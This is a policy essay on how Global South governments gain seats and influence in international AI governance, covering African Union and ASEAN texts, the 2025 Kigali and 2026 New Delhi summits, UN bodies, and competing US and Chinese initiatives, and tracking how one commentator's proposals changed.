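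Adan also warns that countries left out at the start may refuse to join later, and cites two failed agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. These are poor examples because the decisive opposition came from rich countries themselves. The first collapsed after France pulled out in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the second in 2012. Adan does report a counterexample, the global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and the G20 and later won the support of more than 130 countries.

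Chesterman worries mainly that governments of any kind have too little control. Private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed themselves to making their technology laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. The firms' control weakens both positions, because a country can gain a seat, or already have one in the G7, and still have little say over a company's next model.

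### Where the two sides agree

Kerry and the advisory body agree on more than the argument over the count suggests. Both want to spread AI's benefits and build capacity in poorer countries. Kerry accepts the need for international cooperation, and the advisory body calls selectivity "understandable at an early stage". Adan, too, sees a place for talks among a few powerful countries. The remaining dispute is over whether a forum open to everyone should also help shape policies and standards. Most of Okolo's commentary is about skills and infrastructure, so Kerry could endorse much of it.

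Adan, Trager and ten colleagues, including Okolo, try to serve both sides in *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), a paper for the Oxford Martin School. "Voice" means a say in governance, and "access" means being able to use or build advanced AI. Adan and colleagues take seriously the fear in leading AI countries that others could put powerful systems to harmful use, and they consider options for access that range from building models at home to using models that others control. They propose finding shared interests, designing institutions in which more countries can participate, and giving assurances about safety.

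This amounts to a bargain in which countries get more access to AI if they can show they will use it safely. It goes well beyond the 2023 commentary, in which Okolo asked powerful countries to include others without saying what the powerful countries would gain. However, the countries with the technology could set the safety conditions by themselves, and the others would then have access without much say.

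### The African Union and ASEAN texts

Governments can also write their own rules, as Okolo urged them to do. In 2024, the 55-member African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, both issued non-binding texts on AI.

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which ministers adopted in Accra in July, covers the benefits of AI, the capabilities needed to build it, its risks, investment, and cooperation within and beyond Africa. According to the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), governments are to carry it out between 2025 and 2030. Besides environmental harm, Okolo and Raji find three types of risk in it:

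- system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

The strategy is better than the EU's AI Act at identifying what Africans stand to lose, but unlike the Act, with its risk levels, it does not specify which products a regulator should stop.

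For now, regulating AI in Africa falls partly to older laws. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expect data protection law to play a key role. Okolo and Raji report that about 38 African countries have data protection laws that cover automated processing, but they consider these laws insufficient for AI because the laws protect only personal data. The EU's data protection law is a model worldwide, so European ideas may shape how African regulators treat AI even though the African Union's strategy departs from the EU's AI Act.

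ASEAN's guide, published in February (ASEAN 2024), sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security. It advises organisations on four areas: internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, day-to-day operations, and communication with the people affected. The same four headings appear in Singapore's 2020 AI framework. A regional forum can thus have the same imbalance as a global one, with the best-prepared member supplying the draft.

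The guide is closer to EU law than the African strategy is, because it sorts AI systems by risk, as EU law does. Low-risk systems can run with little supervision, while high-risk ones need human control at all times. But the guide has no category of banned systems, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the guide's voluntary advice with the AI Act's legal duties and enforcement. A company that ignores the guide faces no penalty unless a national government creates one. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* predicts that the guide's effect will depend on how far member states draw on it in their national strategies.

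The original guide covered "traditional" AI in commercial use, according to The ASEAN Magazine's *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest*. ASEAN (2025) extended it to generative AI but left frontier and systemic risks for "future consideration". The Bletchley summit had put those risks first more than a year earlier, so the region's governments evidently had other priorities.

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) defends this softer approach, arguing that mutual support and training achieve more than punishment where states have little capacity to enforce rules. That may be true for a ministry learning to buy AI responsibly, but the argument is less convincing for a foreign company that profits from ignoring the advice.

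### The influence of EU law abroad

National bills follow Europe more closely than the regional texts do. Okolo and Raji find the EU's risk-based method in bills from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Brazil's bill would penalise violations and require risk assessments before a system goes on sale. Chile's has four levels of risk, much like the AI Act, while Nigeria's has no risk levels.

Market power explains much of this influence. Foreign companies obey EU law because they want to sell in Europe, which gives their own governments less reason to write different rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", and she describes the United States, China and the EU as three "digital empires". Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, draws on her work but objects that this picture treats all other countries as recipients of rules. Spiniello suggests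 that the African strategy can help governments coordinate their positions before the final stages of negotiations.

Borrowing is not always a sign of weakness, because a legislature can put its own priorities into a European structure. Mexico's bill, for example, requires developers to get copyright holders' consent before training AI on their work. Large markets can also set their own terms. Anthony and colleagues note that India holds online platforms liable for harmful content from their users, and that companies accept this to reach Indian customers. Most of the 118 countries are too small to set terms alone, so Anthony and colleagues recommend that they bargain in groups.

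### The commentary's reception

The commentary has had little visible influence on this debate. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 work by Okolo for the point that AI resources are concentrated in the West. That work is probably the commentary, because they name the same three leading countries as it does. They use it for background on who builds AI, not for its argument about seats in forums. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, also lists the commentary in an online research library.

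There is no evidence that the commentary caused any decision at the UN or the African Union, and the dates make it unlikely. The UN had proposed its advisory body in 2020, and the members had already met when Brookings published the commentary. Okolo was already helping to draft the African Union's strategy, so any influence Okolo had on it more likely came from the drafting than from the commentary.

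## 2025 and 2026: more seats, and the question of influence

Governments in the Global South have had many more seats in AI forums since 2025 than in 2023, and Rwanda and India have hosted large summits. Influence is harder to measure than the number of seats, so for each forum it helps to ask who came, who set the agenda, and what the participants decided or funded.

### Kigali, April 2025

Rwanda's government hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa, which Okolo and Raji say drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. Okolo (2025), who attended, writes in *AI is not Africa's savior* that many delegates were African, but that European and North American development agencies, prominent funders of African AI work, were absent. Okolo's impression was that Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo had kept them away. Few African Union staff came, apart from the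 chair of its Commission and the commissioner for infrastructure and energy.

A Rwandan technology centre organised the summit with the World Economic Forum and chose jobs for Africa's young workforce as the theme. This gave an African host far more control over the agenda than any African government had at Bletchley Park. Companies were also prominent. At a session sponsored by Google and two other organisations, Okolo came across a report that called AI "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa.

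The main result was the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. The declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to support young companies and build infrastructure. That is more than half of what the World Bank estimated it would cost to give the whole continent good internet access. But Okolo and Raji still called the fund "proposed" in their chapter, published nine months after the summit. Okolo had already noted that there was little transparency about what happened to the money promised alongside earlier AI declarations.

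### The Council of Europe convention

The five Latin American governments that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention had a chance to influence a binding text. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Okolo and Raji count 16 signatories as of July 2025, which include neither these five nor any other Global Majority country.

The five countries have no duties under the AI convention because they have not joined it, so helping to write it has not yet given their people any new protection. Their absence does not show that they disliked the result, since governments often take years to sign a treaty they helped write. The treaty's European origin does not rule them out either, because eight non-European countries have signed the Council's older data protection convention.

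### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. Brookings calls the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and most visitors had no part in negotiations, so neither figure is a good measure of influence.

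India changed the summit's focus. Bletchley had focused on the dangers of frontier models, while New Delhi focused on adoption, development and AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to control the AI systems, data and infrastructure it depends on. This is good evidence that hosts can influence the agenda, though France had already moved the series away from safety at the 2025 Paris summit.

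The organisers gave civil society a smaller role. Alanoca and Okolo relay complaints from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that civil society groups were left out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. Nelson's panel, the only all-women panel, got the last session of the last day in a distant room. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

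African governments were thinly represented. Nalwoga, in *India AI Impact Summit*, counts two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo. Rwanda had also co-chaired the preparatory group on human capital. The resulting Delhi Declaration had 92 endorsers, including China, the United States and the rest of the G7, but only 11 were African.

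Nalwoga suspects that the organisers consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the declaration, which is mostly about sharing AI's benefits, something many African governments have asked for. Money may matter more, since Nalwoga also says African countries struggle to pay for regular attendance at such meetings. The 11 African endorsements are still nearly four times the number at Bletchley. The declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, so endorsing it committed governments to little.

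### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 the UN's advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly has since created both. This is probably the best example of a geographically broad group changing how international AI governance works.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and is co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, from July 2026. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel also concludes that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well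 as unequal access to it, which states the problem more clearly than Okolo did in 2023. The panel makes no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought this would politicise its evidence.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat with companies, researchers and civil society. The ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and "bridging the AI divide" was one of its four themes.

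Before the meeting, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports Kerry's view that many UN members care more about sharing in AI than about its dangers. However, the ranking combines all governments, and poorer and richer ones may have answered differently. The ranking also shows that giving a government a seat is a poor substitute for giving its citizens one, since they may worry more about safety than their ministers do.

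The Geneva meeting produced a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a network linking existing AI initiatives. In *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), Chatham House expects the network to help countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and common ways to report incidents. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum version of this by 2027, so at least one small country made a concrete proposal. Chatham House adds that the network cannot bind the United States or China. Neither Chatham House nor Tanner and colleagues mention new money for capacity-building, the governments' first priority.

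Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion, without naming the speakers, in which more than one participant called the Geneva talks the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, also struggled with the same question. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that someone at another UN event that week asked how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat at the table". Baerbock answered that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Her answer explains why the UN is slow, but not how a country with a performative seat could gain influence.

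A commission also met for the first time at that event, the AI for Good summit. Its members include the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but no one from civil society, and it cannot make rules. Stokel-Walker suggests that technical standards may matter more, because whoever writes the tests for AI models helps decide which ones count as safe. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading the standards work on evaluation. Most poorer countries would struggle to supply engineers for that work, so even a standards committee open to everyone can reflect the views of only a few participants.

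Okolo used to write about the UN as an outsider, but by February 2026 she was a policy specialist at its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to the biography in her *Reframing Impact* (2026). Chatham House wants that office to carry the dialogue forward. Okolo still criticizes the UN system. In April she and Alanoca complained that almost half the speakers at the previous year's AI for Good summit came from technology companies.

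### The American position

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which Okolo had hoped the White House would use to involve the Global South. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues describe this as an arrangement between American agencies and developers, whereas the governments in the smaller meeting at Bletchley had at least talked about sharing test results with other countries.

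Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". Yet the United States signed the Delhi Declaration, after not signing the Paris statement a year earlier, and sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva. Brookings infers that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. If so, other countries can expect American officials to attend UN meetings but not to accept limits there.

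Kratsios also promoted the American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries chips, cloud services and models, with finance from US government lenders and help from a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps. Buyers would keep sensitive data within their borders, and officials present this as a route to sovereignty. Keeping data local would satisfy Okolo's 2023 concern about data and local law, but a government that controls its data and not its supply of chips has only part of what sovereignty normally means.

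Full independence is out of reach for most countries, according to a report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies. It recommends that governments identify what they depend on and spread the risk among several suppliers. That is more realistic for a small country than the 2023 commentary's advice to build data centres and cloud services independent of the big American providers.

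### China's organisation and Pax Silica

China and the United States have each formed their own group. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Pakistan and Russia among them. The organisation is outside the UN system, though the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

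Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 6 November, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement (People's Daily Online, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). On 9 November, the ministry gave the number of founding members as 38 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*). The ministry said that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying and still had to get the organisation running.

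The ministry promises practical cooperation and capacity-building in the Global South. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, an official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Founding members might therefore help write rules from the start, as Okolo and Raji want. Their influence will depend on who votes and who funds the organisation. China hosts it in Shanghai and has far more AI resources than any other member from the Global South.

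Speakers in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" and noted how few African countries had joined, though Sudan, Tanzania and Togo have since signed. The speakers also thought that China had so far built capacity abroad mainly by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government can keep using a model it has downloaded whatever happens in Beijing, but it depends on Chinese companies for the next version. Some of those companies have started to release their models in stages.

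Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. According to Tanner and colleagues, it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. These countries hope to gain investment and better access to American technology. The State Department expects to provide modest funding, between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects. The first would speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports, which would help the companies shipping the goods at least as much as it would help Panama build AI.

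Members also depend on decisions in Washington for access to AI models and chips. Many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government put the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 on hold. According to a reporter's summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, a US rule of 16 October 2026 requires a licence to export advanced semiconductors to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The stated reason is that the chips could end up in China. Brazil and Indonesia had joined the Chinese organisation three months earlier, but the rule is not simply a penalty for joining, since Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not among the members named at its launch.

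Countries do not have to choose one side. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and may get better terms by playing the two powers against each other than by being loyal to either. This is easier for a country with something both powers want, such as minerals, than for a small island state.

### How Okolo's position changed

In writings from 2025 and 2026, Okolo keeps much of the 2023 commentary, including its emphasis on skills and infrastructure, but asks more of forums and trusts companies less.

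| Subject | The 2023 commentary | Writings of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International forums | Include the Global South in roundtables, working groups and advisory bodies | Let Global Majority countries help start agreements, rotate the leadership and measure inclusion |
| Location | No proposal | Build regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta |
| Cost of attending | No proposal | Fund travel and help with visa and budget barriers |
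| Technology companies | Form partnerships to build skills faster | First check the long-term price and who gets the data |
| Technology | Invest in data centres and cloud computing | Also use small models and methods that need less computing power |

The article on Kigali expands on a warning that Okolo made only briefly in 2023, that AI is no panacea. She objects to "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems, and points out that the companies promoting it want African governments as customers. She argues that electricity, internet access and education are worth paying for even if the AI boom ends. This partly supplies the priorities missing from her 2023 list, because a finance minister could start with whatever would be useful without AI. Her remark that AI systems are "quite far" from general intelligence has held up less well than her spending advice, which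 does not depend on it.

The change is clearest in what Okolo says about companies, since her 2023 commentary set no terms for partnerships with them. In *Reframing Impact*, she warns that a company may offer a government low prices for a few years and then raise them beyond what the government can afford. She also says that Meta has helped draft national AI strategies in African countries such as Nigeria, and that contracts may contain data clauses that officials lack the expertise to spot.

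Okolo and Raji's January 2026 chapter has the most detailed proposals on forums. They reject inviting Global Majority countries "to participate on the sidelines" and want regional working groups with real power to make decisions. But they address these proposals mostly to Global Majority governments, which can do little to change a forum such as the G7 from outside. India was in charge in New Delhi, yet by Alanoca and Okolo's own account, industry set much of the tone, which suggests that rotating the leadership is not enough either.

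Okolo and Raji also call for "clear metrics" of inclusion but don't name any. Measured by number of delegates, New Delhi would be the most inclusive AI summit ever held. A better measure would be how many of a government's proposals appear in the final text, or how often its objections change the wording.

Alanoca and Okolo ask the organisers of the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to include civil society in designing the agenda, choose dates that suit people from different regions, and support those who cannot easily afford one of the world's most expensive cities. Okolo and Raji had suggested that Global Majority countries set up their own travel funds. Asking the hosts makes more sense, because the governments that most need such a fund are the least able to pay into it.
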